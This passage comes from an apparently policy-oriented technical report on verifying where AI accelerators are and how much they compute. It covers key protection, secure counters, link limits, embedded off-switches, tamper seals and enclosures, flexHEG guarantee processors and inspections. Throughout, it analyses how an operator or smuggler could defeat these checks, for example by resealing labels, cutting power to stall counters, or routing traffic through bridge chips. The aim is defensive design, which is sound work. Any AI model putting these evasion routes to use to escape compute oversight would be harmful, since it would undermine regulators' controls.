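Representative Foster says Nvidia told him it could implement the mandates, which suggests that the company is more confident in private than its trade association is in public. Βλαχάκης (2026), in *NVIDIA*, an article on the Greek site Techblog, gives a broader version, in which Nvidia told Foster that it can locate its chips. Nvidia has confirmed neither version. Even if Foster's recollection is accurate, it doesn't settle the dispute, because Nvidia might be able to estimate where a cooperative customer's chips are and still doubt that the estimate would hold up under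 attack or in court.

Whether timing is ready has legal consequences. The committee version that Rehman quotes requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. If a chip maker persuaded Commerce that timing wasn't ready on that day, it could argue for periodic audits instead, and a later demonstration that timing works might not change the initial requirement. If Commerce wants to keep timing available, it should start measuring installed accelerators now, recording signing times, round-trip times from each main export market, and the share of chips at their declared locations that fail to reply.

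## Security built into the silicon

Timing a chip's replies proves little if somebody has copied the key that signs them. A firmware update can change how accelerators already in service use that key, but it can't move the key out of the fuses where the factory stored it. A new chip design can protect the key better, count operations in circuits that no software can reset, and block part of the chip's logic until somebody outside authorises its use. However, designers need years to bring such a chip to market, and they can't correct most circuit errors after manufacture.

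The table lists the main features. Apart from the one percentage, the costs are rough engineering judgements, because the proposals contain almost no measurements.

| Feature | What it makes harder | Area and power | Risk to yield or reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key from manufacturing variation | Reading the key from a chip that is off | Small | The key may fail to reappear as the chip ages |
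| Separate security processor | Stealing the key through software flaws | Small | A fault in it can stop the whole chip |
| Hardening against faults and leaks | Skipping checks; working out the key from power use | Small, but signing gets slower | Sensors may react to ordinary power noise |
| Protected counters | Under-reporting use | Small, plus wiring to the arithmetic units | Permanent memory wears out |
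| Link limits | Building large clusters | Fast encryption circuits at every link | The group may reject a replacement chip |
| Embedded off-switches | Using a chip without permission | About 0.5% of area; power unknown | A faulty block can disable part of the chip |

### Where the key comes from and what guards it

A laboratory with a good electron microscope may be able to read a key stored in a chip's fuses, even when the chip is off. If the factory generated the key outside the chip, somebody could also have kept a copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by Aidan O'Gara and colleagues, recommends avoiding this second problem by having the chip generate its own key pair.

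A physically unclonable function (PUF) lets a chip derive its key from tiny manufacturing differences, so the key isn't stored anywhere on the chip when the power is off. In a common version, the chip switches on a small block of memory and reads which cells settle at 0 and which at 1. Each chip has its own pattern, which is nearly the same every time. An error-correcting circuit removes the small differences between readings, and the chip computes its key from the result.

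The error correction has to be very reliable. If each of the 10,000 chips in the example fleet restarted once a week, the fleet would restart 520,000 times a year. If the key failed to reappear once in a million restarts, the fleet would have about one failure every two years. A rate of one in 10,000 would cause 52 failures a year, more than four times the permitted number of false alarms, unless a second attempt usually succeeded.

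A PUF also does little against an operator whose chips are running, because the chip has to compute the key before using it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a memory-based PUF doesn't protect the rest of the chip from tampering. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a judgement that PUFs need more research before anyone relies on them to identify AI chips.

A separate security processor would probably help more. It holds the key and does only a few jobs, such as signing messages and checking signatures. If it has its own memory, a flaw in the main processor does not give an attacker direct access to the key. It is also small enough that engineers may be able to prove mathematically that some attacks cannot work.

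The H100 already restricts its factory key to one small processor. But according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia's GPUs have no region devoted only to security and instead have a broader-purpose GPU System Processor. An agency should ask Nvidia which processor can read the key and what other code runs on it. Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would let outsiders inspect the security circuit, but the verifier must also confirm that the rest of the chip depends on that circuit.

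Two kinds of attack work on a running chip without altering its circuits. In fault injection, the attacker briefly lowers the supply voltage or fires a laser at the chip to make it skip a step, such as rejecting a bad signature. In a side-channel attack, the attacker records the chip's power use or radio emissions while it signs data, then works out the key from the recording.

Designers can resist fault injection by adding voltage sensors and repeating important checks at random moments. They counter side-channel attacks with calculations that take the same time whatever the key, and with circuits that even out power use. Both make signing slower, which makes a location check less precise.

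It is unclear how well these defences would work on AI chips. According to O'Gara and colleagues, much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, while AI chips draw hundreds of watts. A sensor that mistook a sudden change in workload for an attack would interrupt a legitimate customer's job. Attackers are also improving, and some have used machine learning to defeat established side-channel defences.

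### Counting operations to check claims about training

A regulator who wants to measure how much computation an operator has used for training needs a meter in the chip. In O'Gara and colleagues' "secure meter" design, circuits count arithmetic operations and data transfers. The user cannot reset the totals, and the security processor can sign them. The arithmetic total shows how much work the chip did, and the chip's traffic with other chips helps indicate whether they worked together on one large job.

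If each accelerator in the example fleet performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the whole fleet would take about 29 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the amount of training compute above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. To check a claim that no training run passed this threshold, the verifier would collect a signed total from every chip at the start and end of the period. The sum of the increases is the most that any training run in the building can have used. If it is below 10<sup>25</sup>, the operator has supported the claim without revealing anyone's model or data.

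If the sum is higher, the operator has to show which jobs used the operations. Baker and colleagues propose that trusted firmware sign a record of each job and the computing time it took. Hiding a job would then leave a gap between the records and the total. But an operator could fill the gap by overstating the work done in another job, so the verifier also needs an independent estimate of what each job should require. The verifier also can't tell from the totals whether a training run continued in another building.

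A 64-bit counter can count to about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which a chip in this example would reach in less than 13 hours, so the meter must count in larger units or use more bits. It must also keep its total when the power is cut. Permanent memory is too slow to update after every operation and wears out, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest copying the total perhaps once an hour, with a capacitor to power one last copy if the supply fails. Without the capacitor, an operator could cut the power every 59 minutes and the stored total would never rise. The chip could instead add a fixed amount at every start, but that would overstate use by honest operators who restart often.

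### Why today's counters are weak evidence

Current accelerators already count operations, memory accesses and traffic over their links, but these counters are meant for debugging and tuning software, and users can reset them. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to build a meter, but also the weakest against an adversary because they are accessible through firmware. In a dishonest data centre, the verifier can't even assume that the readings come from a real chip. Saleh K. (2026) warns in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that resourceful adversaries can modify or virtualise a GPU.

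The available readings also have practical limits. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that uses nine basic readings, including power, temperature and memory use. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation provides them without slowing the customer's work, but none of them counts operations. Reading the more detailed counters with Nvidia's Nsight Compute tool adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

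Even the power reading is hard to use as evidence. Nvidia states an accuracy of ±5% only for two old chip generations, Fermi and Kepler, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). Nvidia gives no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter on the GA100, the Ampere chip in the A100 accelerator.

A sensor outside the chip can provide a cross-check that the owner's software cannot alter. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil to record 23.4 hours of GPU current while the GPU was idle, training models or answering requests. A detector fitted only to permitted work (idling and answering requests) flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing training, even when the training used one of five disguises. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording the permitted work, the detector can later miss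 hidden training. The verifier would therefore have to control what ran on the chip during that recording.

Protected meters remain a proposal. Ansari says on-chip metering needs research and development, citing an assessment by Barnett and colleagues that found no working prototypes.

### Limiting the links between chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A chip designed not to join a large group would be much less useful for such training, though it could still answer requests or train small models.

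O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit connections between chips. The first is a fixed set, in which each chip exchanges data quickly with the other chips in its group, called a pod, and only slowly with anything else. The second is an adjustable cap, in which each chip checks the identities of the chips it connects to and blocks connections beyond a number that the regulator can change. Encryption could enforce either limit, because a chip without the right key could not read its neighbours' traffic. Some recent systems already encrypt traffic between GPUs, and makers could build on that work.

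The effect of a bandwidth limit depends greatly on whether it applies to each chip or to the whole pod. A proposal that grew out of a BIS request for comment would allow less than 1 GB a second outside a pod. If pods training a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) exchange two bytes per parameter, each exchange carries 2,000 GB. That takes 33 minutes if the whole pod is limited to 1 GB a second, but about eight seconds if the limit applies to each chip and a pod of 256 chips shares the work.

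An attacker can also get around a link limit by sending data through the server's ordinary processor, which is slower, or by tampering with a few chips and using them as bridges between pods. Engineers are also learning to train models with less communication between chips. Ansari cites companies that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. He rates chip-level link limits as speculative.

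A link limit doesn't look worthwhile for export control. A smuggler who takes whole servers gets groups of eight accelerators that can still connect to one another, and honest operators need permission whenever they replace a broken chip.

### Embedded off-switches

James Petrie, who designed the firmware licence for existing chips, proposed a much stronger version for new ones in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. A firmware licence depends on a few checks in one place, so an attacker who defeats them unlocks the chip. Petrie's newer design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the die. Each block checks for permission separately and controls a small piece of logic that the chip needs. The main version works as follows:

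1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, and the logic it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit random number from small, unpredictable variations in the timing of a circuit.
3. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks, and its owner sends them to the authoriser, which could be a regulator.
4. The authoriser signs a licence for each number with a private key that it keeps away from the chip.
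5. The block checks its licence against a public key wired into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the block increases its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its piece of logic until it receives another licence.

The controlled logic could be part of an adder, or a switch that sends data left or right depending on its address. If enough of these pieces stop, the chip produces wrong answers. An old licence won't work because each licence matches a single random number. The main version stores no secret that an attacker could extract.

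An attacker normally needs only one weakness, but here must defeat blocks all over the chip without damaging the logic beside them. An attacker who can bypass each block with 99.9% reliability has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of bypassing all 10,000 without a failure. Bypassing all of them might not be necessary, though. Petrie refers to every block in one passage and to a majority in another, and the number required depends on how well a workload can avoid the disabled parts.

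Ansari objects that the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface with no tamper-proof boundary. This seems like a minor weakness, since an attacker would have to edit thousands of blocks on every chip. A flaw shared by all the blocks would be more serious.

Ten thousand copies of one circuit all contain the same mistakes, and a stolen licence key is as dangerous here as in the firmware scheme. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block, using different keys for different batches of chips, and again requiring several signatures.

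He sketches three alternative blocks:

- One replaces the random number with a counter in permanent fuses. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 fuse bits.
- Another uses a secret key that the block shares with the authoriser, because future quantum computers may break common public-key methods. Petrie cites an area of 20 square micrometres for the encryption circuit on an older manufacturing process. That looks like a mistake, since it leaves room for only a few dozen logic gates and the cipher needs thousands.
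- The last uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 that the block picks at random. After about 100 licences, half the bits are public.

Petrie estimates that an attacker would then need about a year of guessing to fake a licence for the last kind of block, with a one-second delay per attempt. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that 25 of the 50 bits are still secret every time. If the block picks new bits after each failed guess, some picks will contain far fewer secret bits. The average chance of success per guess is then (3/4)<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At one or two seconds a guess, faking a licence takes three to six weeks.

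### What the off-switch would cost and what exists

Engineers have published circuits for this kind of signature with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. Petrie converts this to about 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. If the price of a $30,000 chip rose in proportion, the blocks would add $150.

The estimate leaves out power, and the effect on yield could matter more than the area. If one block in a million were faulty, about 1% of chips would contain at least one faulty block. A maker could design the chip to work around faulty blocks, but an attacker could then try to exploit that workaround.

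Communication looks manageable. Petrie expects each chip to send out about 10 kB, although 10,000 blocks with 128-bit numbers would produce 160 kB. Renewing the example fleet's 100 million licences daily would require the authoriser to sign about 1,160 a second, which ordinary servers can do. Restarts are a bigger problem, because every chip needs new licences after losing power. Some data centres that isolate their machines from the internet may also refuse to send the numbers out.

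Nobody appears to have built the off-switch. The signature circuits and random-number generators exist separately, but Petrie reports no prototype or simulation of a complete block, let alone of a chip containing many of them. He calculates his figures from other people's components. In theory, the design is strong enough for the example, since he aims to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. But like a firmware licence, it would break the example's rule against disabling chips.

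### Six reasons to doubt a chip's own security

Baker and colleagues list six challenges in relying on security features inside AI chips. They consider states that cheat on an international agreement, possibly with help from their chip makers, so some of the challenges are less serious for the example fleet.

The first is the industry's mixed record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. But makers can improve. Breaking the secure boot of iPhones was common in the early to mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose owners haven't updated them for years. Baker and colleagues want AI chip makers to adopt open, dedicated security designs only after experts have examined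 them thoroughly.

The second challenge is poor security practice. Hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had no programme that paid researchers for reporting flaws, and companies with such programmes rarely offered more than $100,000. The operator in the example could easily outbid them with his $10 million budget. The paper proposes having world-class testers attack the chips, perhaps through an international competition or intelligence agencies. A regulator could require such a test before approving a chip.

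Chipmakers also have to weigh security against speed and release dates. One that delays a chip to fix a flaw may lose sales to a rival. Baker and colleagues suggest moving verification into separate hardware, such as a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure, so its designers can put security first.

A fourth difficulty is that the verifier may not trust the companies that design and manufacture the chip. The proposed remedy is to disclose the design and compare it with a sample of finished chips under a microscope. The example requirement avoids most of this difficulty because it assumes the maker can be trusted. If the verifier doesn't trust the maker, Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the maker's key for approving firmware and have the verifier approve it instead.

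The fifth challenge, the owner's control of the building, applies most directly to the example. Better chip design can block digital attacks, but the paper's defense against physical attacks also relies on monitoring, for instance with tamper-evident cameras.

Nobody can patch a flaw in the circuits or in the permanent code that starts the chip. Apple has had such a flaw in its phones. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing the example fleet of 10,000 chips would cost $300 million. The cheaper remedies are to revoke the affected keys or to stop using the chips as evidence and verify them another way. Either could leave the verifier without signed replies from the whole fleet on the same day, so a regulator should have inspectors and records ready before it depends on a silicon feature.

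### How long it takes to replace the installed base

A feature in new silicon spreads only as fast as customers buy new chips. Suppose it ships in every new accelerator three years from now, the number of installed chips doubles each year, and nobody retires any. For every chip in use today, there will be eight after three years, all without the feature. After four years there will be 16, of which eight have it. After five years, 24 out of 32 will have it. In general, the share is

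1 − 2<sup>−(*t* − *s*)/*T*</sup>

where *t* is the time from now, *s* the time until the feature ships and *T* the doubling time.

Some of these inputs have published estimates. Ansari reports that CNAS expected leading chip firms to take between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms. Petrie cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months.

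| Assumptions | Half covered | Three quarters | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships in 3 years; doubles every 12 months | 4.0 years | 5.0 years | 6.3 years |
| Ships in 18 months; doubles every 10 months | 2.3 years | 3.2 years | 4.3 years |
| Ships in 4 years; doubles every 10 months | 4.8 years | 5.7 years | 6.8 years |

The last two rows show shares of computing power. The share of chips would be lower, because newer chips are faster. The 18-month case looks optimistic, because CNAS published its estimate in 2024 and in April 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip meters and off-switches as needing research and development. CNAS allowed another four years for the chips to become widespread enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

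Retiring old chips would speed up the change. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator lasts about three years. If production also doubles every year, 57% of chips in use would have the feature one year after it shipped, 86% after two years and all of them after three. But a chip that leaves a legal data centre may be resold rather than scrapped, and an old accelerator without the feature could become more attractive to smugglers.

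The longer the feature is delayed, the more chips will never have it. If the stock of chips doubles every year and none are retired, a one-year delay doubles that number. If makers started development only when the Chip Security Act's later study led to a requirement, perhaps in December 2030, the CNAS estimate implies that the first chips with the feature would ship between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. An operator who replaced the example fleet after three years, at the end of 2029, would have to buy another 10,000 accelerators without it.

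## Tamper protection and physical inspection

Physical protection can be added to chips already in use. An inspector could seal the servers in the example fleet next month, and engineers could later fit enclosures around accelerators that have already run for years. Both measures would reduce the main weakness of timed replies by making it harder for the operator to reach a chip's key.

A seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it. A tamper-responding enclosure erases its keys when someone breaks in, so it also works between inspections, but it costs more and can erase the keys by mistake. Neither prevents someone from removing a whole server with its seal or enclosure intact, so the verifier still needs to time the chips' replies to its queries or count the chips on site.

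### Seals and surface marks

The simplest seal is a numbered label or a loop of wire across a joint. One seal on the lid of an eight-accelerator server covers all the accelerators. Seals across the screws of each accelerator's cooler would also show which accelerator somebody had removed. At each visit, an inspector compares the seals with the record from the previous visit.

Labels are weak protection, since the smugglers allegedly got past them with hair dryers. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that even some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but they doubt that anyone could do this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. Whether anyone would notice depends on the quality of the forgeries. If resealing one accelerator takes an hour, the operator in the example could reseal 1,000 for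 1,000 hours of wages, which he can easily afford. Seals would deter him only if some forgeries might be spotted or an employee might report the scheme.

A random surface pattern is harder to copy than a serial number. An inspector can photograph the scratches on a metal part under a microscope, or brush clear lacquer containing glitter across a joint and photograph how the flakes settle. Arms-control researchers developed similar marks for identifying missiles. A forger would have to place hundreds of flakes at the right positions and angles, and opening the joint would crack the lacquer. However, comparing later photographs with the originals reveals only changes made since the first visit, so inspectors can't use them to detect earlier swaps in a fleet already in service.

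Seals are harder to use on accelerators than on stored goods because accelerators need repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,000 H100s and stopped 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stops. At that rate, 10,000 accelerators would have up to 1,500 hardware stops a year. If one in five led a technician to open a server, the operator would have a legitimate reason to break about 300 seals a year.

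Repairs can break seals, so a broken seal shouldn't trigger an alarm by itself. The operator should announce each repair, film it, return the faulty part and apply a new seal from a numbered stock. The verifier should also compare the repair rate with that of similar fleets, since fake repairs would be an easy way to hide thefts.

### Enclosures that detect an intrusion

A conductive mesh is a thin track that runs back and forth inside the walls of an enclosure, with gaps so narrow that a drill would cut or short-circuit it. A circuit constantly measures the mesh's resistance or its capacitance (how much charge it holds). If the value changes, the circuit can erase the cryptographic keys within milliseconds. A battery keeps the circuit working when the power is off. Designers can store the keys in memory that loses its contents without power, so that removing the battery erases them too.

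Another method uses an antenna inside the enclosure to record how radio signals bounce off the walls and parts. Inserting a tool changes the pattern. Petrie and Aarne caution that tests of one such prototype used only metallic probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, and unusual voltages or temperatures.

The mesh can also serve as a physically unclonable function, which derives the key from the enclosure itself. Drilling changes the mesh, so the key can't be produced again. This design needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne note that producing the key may take seconds. That is too slow to stop a fast attack on a running chip, so they suggest adding active sensors.

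A key-forming enclosure is better at proving an accelerator's identity than at preventing its use. To stop a tampered accelerator from running, the key would have to unlock something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware. If every chip used the same firmware, one leaked copy would defeat the scheme.

| Measure | Sign of an intrusion | Needs constant power | What happens without a visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
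| Numbered seal | Torn label or cut wire | No | Nothing |
| Surface mark | New photographs don't match | No | Nothing |
| Conductive mesh | Resistance or capacitance changes | Yes | The circuit erases the keys |
| Key-forming enclosure | The key doesn't reappear | No | The device can't sign after its next start |

If an enclosure is added to an existing accelerator such as the H100, the enclosure's sensors have no obvious way to erase the chip's private key, because the factory burned it into fuses. The retrofit therefore needs a second key, stored in memory that the sensors can erase, and the verifier should require signatures from both keys.

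A regulator who wanted prevention could go further and have the enclosure destroy the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that send a damaging voltage through the chip, many one-way electrical links that permanently disable its circuits, and a reactive material that burns it. They consider the capacitors suitable for a retrofit, while the one-way links need a new chip design. Any of these would break the example's rule against disabling chips, so the fleet's enclosures would only erase keys.

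### What banks already use

Banks keep the keys for checking card PINs and authorising payments in hardware security modules, small computers built to protect secrets from people who can touch them. The usual benchmark for these modules is FIPS 140-3, an American federal standard with four levels of physical security:

| Level | Main physical requirement | Rough equivalent for an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
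| 1 | Production-grade parts, with no special protection | An ordinary server |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, such as seals, and an opaque covering | A sealed server with regular visits |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases the keys if somebody opens a cover or door | A hard case with switches under the lid |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, immediate erasure, and protection against abnormal temperature and voltage | A complete mesh with sensors and a battery |

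Level 2 could be enough against a covert operator if inspectors visit often and the seals are good. Level 4 is closer to what a chip would need in a hostile laboratory. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with a level 4 rating in April 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. They knew of no publicly reported breaks of these devices, but thought nation-states could probably defeat the best current enclosures at an unknown cost per device.

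Researchers in Cambridge broke an older IBM module by exploiting its software, without penetrating its enclosure. A strong enclosure is therefore little evidence that the code inside it is secure, and a certificate for the enclosure would not cover the whole product.

### Why a bank's enclosure won't fit an accelerator

A security module usually draws tens of watts, compared with about 700 for an H100 and up to 1,200 for a B200. The temperature difference across a layer of material between the die and its cooler is roughly

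Δ*T* = *P* × *L* / (*A* × *k*)

where *P* is the power, *L* the thickness of the layer, *A* the area of the die and *k* the material's ability to conduct heat. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, applied this to a copper wall 2 cm thick, with 700 watts passing through a die of 820 square millimetres. The difference is about 42°C, so the die would reach 62°C if the outer surface stayed at 20°C. That looks manageable, and real copper would do better because it also spreads heat sideways.

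But plain copper can't detect tampering. If the mesh sat in a plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick, with a typical thermal conductivity (*k*) of 0.3 watts per metre per degree, the film alone would make the die about 285°C hotter. An ordinary mesh therefore can't go between the die and its cooler. The enclosure has to contain the cooler as well, and the heat has to leave through the enclosure's wall.

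An air-cooled enclosure needs openings in its wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but gives a tool no straight path. With liquid cooling, pipes can cross the wall through a similar barrier, or a closed loop inside can pass its heat to a second loop outside. The closed loop needs fewer openings, but its pump may fail, and repairing it would mean opening an enclosure that is supposed to stay shut.

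The high-speed links between accelerators are another difficulty, because any data that crosses the enclosure wall must be encrypted, or the operator could read or alter it on the cable. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, compared with 0.5% for its slower connection to the server. An enclosure around a whole eight-accelerator server would keep the fast links inside and avoid most of this overhead.

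A larger enclosure is easier to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around one accelerator model. But it can make tampering more profitable, because defeating one enclosure gives a smuggler several chips. If defeating an enclosure costs $12,000 and the assumed profit per chip is $10,000 before that cost, a smuggler loses $2,000 on an enclosure with one accelerator and makes $68,000 on one with eight.

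The other drawback is repairs. Suppose 5% of accelerators fail each year. With individual enclosures, the operator replaces about 500 units a year in the example fleet without opening any enclosures. With server enclosures, about a third of the 1,250 servers will contain a failed chip within a year. With a rack of 72 accelerators in each enclosure, almost every rack will. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that a rack can keep working after some failures. This is easier when the chips connect through central switches than when they connect in a grid, as Google's do, because one failed chip in a grid disrupts the routes between others.

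False triggers matter far more for AI chips than for a bank's security modules. If a module erases its keys by mistake, the bank can restore them from a backup to another module. If an accelerator's enclosure erased its keys by mistake, the accelerator would need a visit and a new key from the maker. If the enclosure were designed to destroy the chip, a false trigger would cost $30,000, or $240,000 for a full server.

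The example allows 12 false alarms a year. With 10,000 individual enclosures, each one can go off by mistake only once in about 830 years on average, even if nothing else causes false alarms. With 1,250 server enclosures, the figure is 104 years. These averages assume that the triggers are independent. A cooling failure could overheat a whole hall and erase thousands of keys in an hour, so the sensors have to tolerate the worst heat that the accelerators can survive. Petrie and colleagues noted in 2024 that enclosures for GPUs may require different calibration from existing ones because GPUs run at high temperatures.

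### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most developed proposal for a protected accelerator is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The idea came from David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the British public funding body that commissioned the 2025 reports on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an accelerator and a small guarantee processor inside the same tamper-protected enclosure. The guarantee processor checks what the accelerator does against a set of rules and signs statements about the result.

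In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor or a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. Petrie and Aarne call this an interlock. It lets the guarantee processor use encryption to limit which other chips the accelerator can communicate with. This requires the verifier to trust the guarantee processor, but not the accelerator's secret firmware.

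To earn trust in the processor, its designers would publish the design so that outsiders could check it against finished chips. An enclosure could also contain three processors from different manufacturers, which would vote on each result. Updates could require several signatures, as with Petrie's firmware licences.

In the example fleet, the guarantee processor could answer the landmark servers on the accelerator's behalf. Before signing each reply, it would check that the accelerator is still connected and that the sensors have detected no intrusion. Its signing key would be stored in erasable memory. If somebody opened the enclosure, the key would be erased and the verifier would receive no valid reply to its next request.

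Without the enclosure, the operator could unplug the guarantee processor, leave it in the licensed building to respond to the landmarks, and send the accelerator to China.

A flexHEG could also support claims about training. Petrie and Aarne describe a log in which each guarantee processor records how many operations every contributing accelerator has performed. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip simply added the incoming total to its own, A would show 5,000 because its first 2,000 operations would be counted twice. The log keeps a separate entry for each chip, so A shows the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 MB, which is small compared with the data that accelerators normally exchange.

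The operator could still try to hide earlier work by importing a half-trained model as "outside data". Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor approve such data or that the system delay it, perhaps for months. Either rule would burden honest customers who regularly load new data. Neither is necessary for an export-control scheme that checks only location.

The guarantee processor's flexibility also worries buyers, because a processor that can block an accelerator could serve as a kill switch. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues propose letting owners set the rules themselves or limit the processor to making signed statements. They also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that a hacker can't trigger it remotely. A fleet under the example requirement would use the signed statements but not blocking.

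### Building it in or adding it later

| | Integrated version | Retrofitted version |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | On the accelerator's die or circuit board | On a plug-in card, or in place of the network card or management controller |
| Enclosure | Around the chip, the board or both | Around an existing board, server or rack |
| Help needed | The accelerator's maker | The data centre, and often the maker of the replaced part |
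| Main weakness | Does nothing for chips already sold | Easier to separate from the accelerator or feed false data |
| Published time estimate | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI work | 2–3 years, including fitting |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add the integrated version to all leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to drop out of leading AI development.

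*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a retrofit would take one to two years to develop, followed by a year of mass production and fitting. Retrofitting is quicker because the added processor can be much simpler than an accelerator and doesn't have to wait for a new chip generation. This estimate covers only location checks. For flexHEGs that also monitor a chip's work, the paper gives two to five years.

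Petrie and Aarne say that deployment could take two to four years if the parts are easy to integrate. If they aren't, it could have to wait for new accelerators. They estimate 2–10 person-years of work to adapt existing tamper-evidence methods and 10–40 to design a guarantee processor. A full programme, including software that checks claims about training, would cost $10 million to $100 million.

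If development started now, the example fleet would get its enclosures between late 2028 and late 2029. Its operator might replace the accelerators at the end of 2029 anyway, so a retrofit programme would be more useful if the enclosure also fitted the next generation of servers. This is another reason to design the enclosure around the server rather than one accelerator model.

What a retrofit can prove also depends on which part it replaces. The network card sits on the path between servers and can monitor their traffic, so Petrie and Aarne prefer that third parties start there. A management controller is easier to swap, but it is off the main data path and so easier to feed false data. A plug-in card might be able to read the accelerator's memory directly, but Nvidia's confidential-computing mode currently blocks such access. An H100 operator who needed that mode for signed identities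 could not use the card's memory checks at the same time, though this doesn't matter for proving location alone.

Installation requires physical access to every server. If two technicians need four hours for each of the 1,250 servers, the work takes 10,000 person-hours and costs about $80,000 in lost rental income at $2 per accelerator-hour. The verifier should have someone present to count and identify the whole fleet during installation. This can't recover accelerators that were removed earlier, and Scher and Thiergart consider finding existing chips a weak point of any retrofit.

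The finished enclosure has no published price. Petrie and Aarne guess that data centres might accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary use and 5% if a regulation required it. On a $30,000 accelerator, 5% is $1,500, which would have to cover the processor, sensors, case and changes to the cooling.

There is little evidence from prototypes. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a demonstration using off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025 there was also a prototype based on detailed power measurements. Nobody appears to have published results from 2025 or 2026 for a complete enclosure around a data-centre accelerator, either under full load or under attack. Until somebody does, an agency should treat the two-to-three-year estimate as a plan and not count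 on delivery by then.

### Visits, video and mailed-in chips

Inspectors can start without any of this engineering. On a site visit, they choose the servers, bring their own equipment and look for signs that the servers have been opened. They can unplug a server's network cables and use their own laptop to have its accelerators sign new random numbers. The server then can't easily pass the request to a chip in another country. It could still sign with a copied key, so the inspectors should also open some servers and compare the accelerators with earlier photographs.

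In a live video inspection, an auditor tells an employee where to point the camera. This saves travel and works well for a quick question about a few silent chips. But the operator controls the camera, the route and the equipment in view, and the video doesn't prove which country the room is in. Detailed surface marks may also be impossible to check over video.

In a mail-in inspection, the operator sends selected accelerators to the verifier. A laboratory can examine them more thoroughly than an inspector in a server hall can, which makes this a good way to look for tampering. It doesn't help much with checking location, because the verifier can't tell where a chip was before it was shipped. Sending 300 accelerators away for two weeks would also cost about $200,000 in lost rental income.

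These differences fit CSET's finding that video and mail-in inspections are not secure enough. The decisive advantage of an in-person visit is that the inspector produces the evidence instead of the operator.

Avellar recommends on-site inspections for high-risk exports rather than routinely, because inspections take so much labour. BIS, the exporter or an accredited independent auditor could carry them out, though no accreditation system exists yet. Exporters have a commercial interest in the result, so an independent auditor looks like the best choice for routine work, provided the inspected company doesn't choose the auditor.

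Between visits, cameras can watch the servers and the exits. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install their own cameras facing the chips, and cite the monitoring of sites under nuclear arms treaties as a precedent for watching what passes through the gates. Cameras could also film customers' screens or staff, so their positions need to be agreed in advance.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest comparing a site's power use with what its declared chips should draw. This is better at revealing large numbers of extra chips than small numbers of missing ones. By their figure of about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, 100 missing accelerators would reduce the example fleet's power use by 0.13 megawatts, or 1%, which normal changes in workload would hide.

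### How many chips to check

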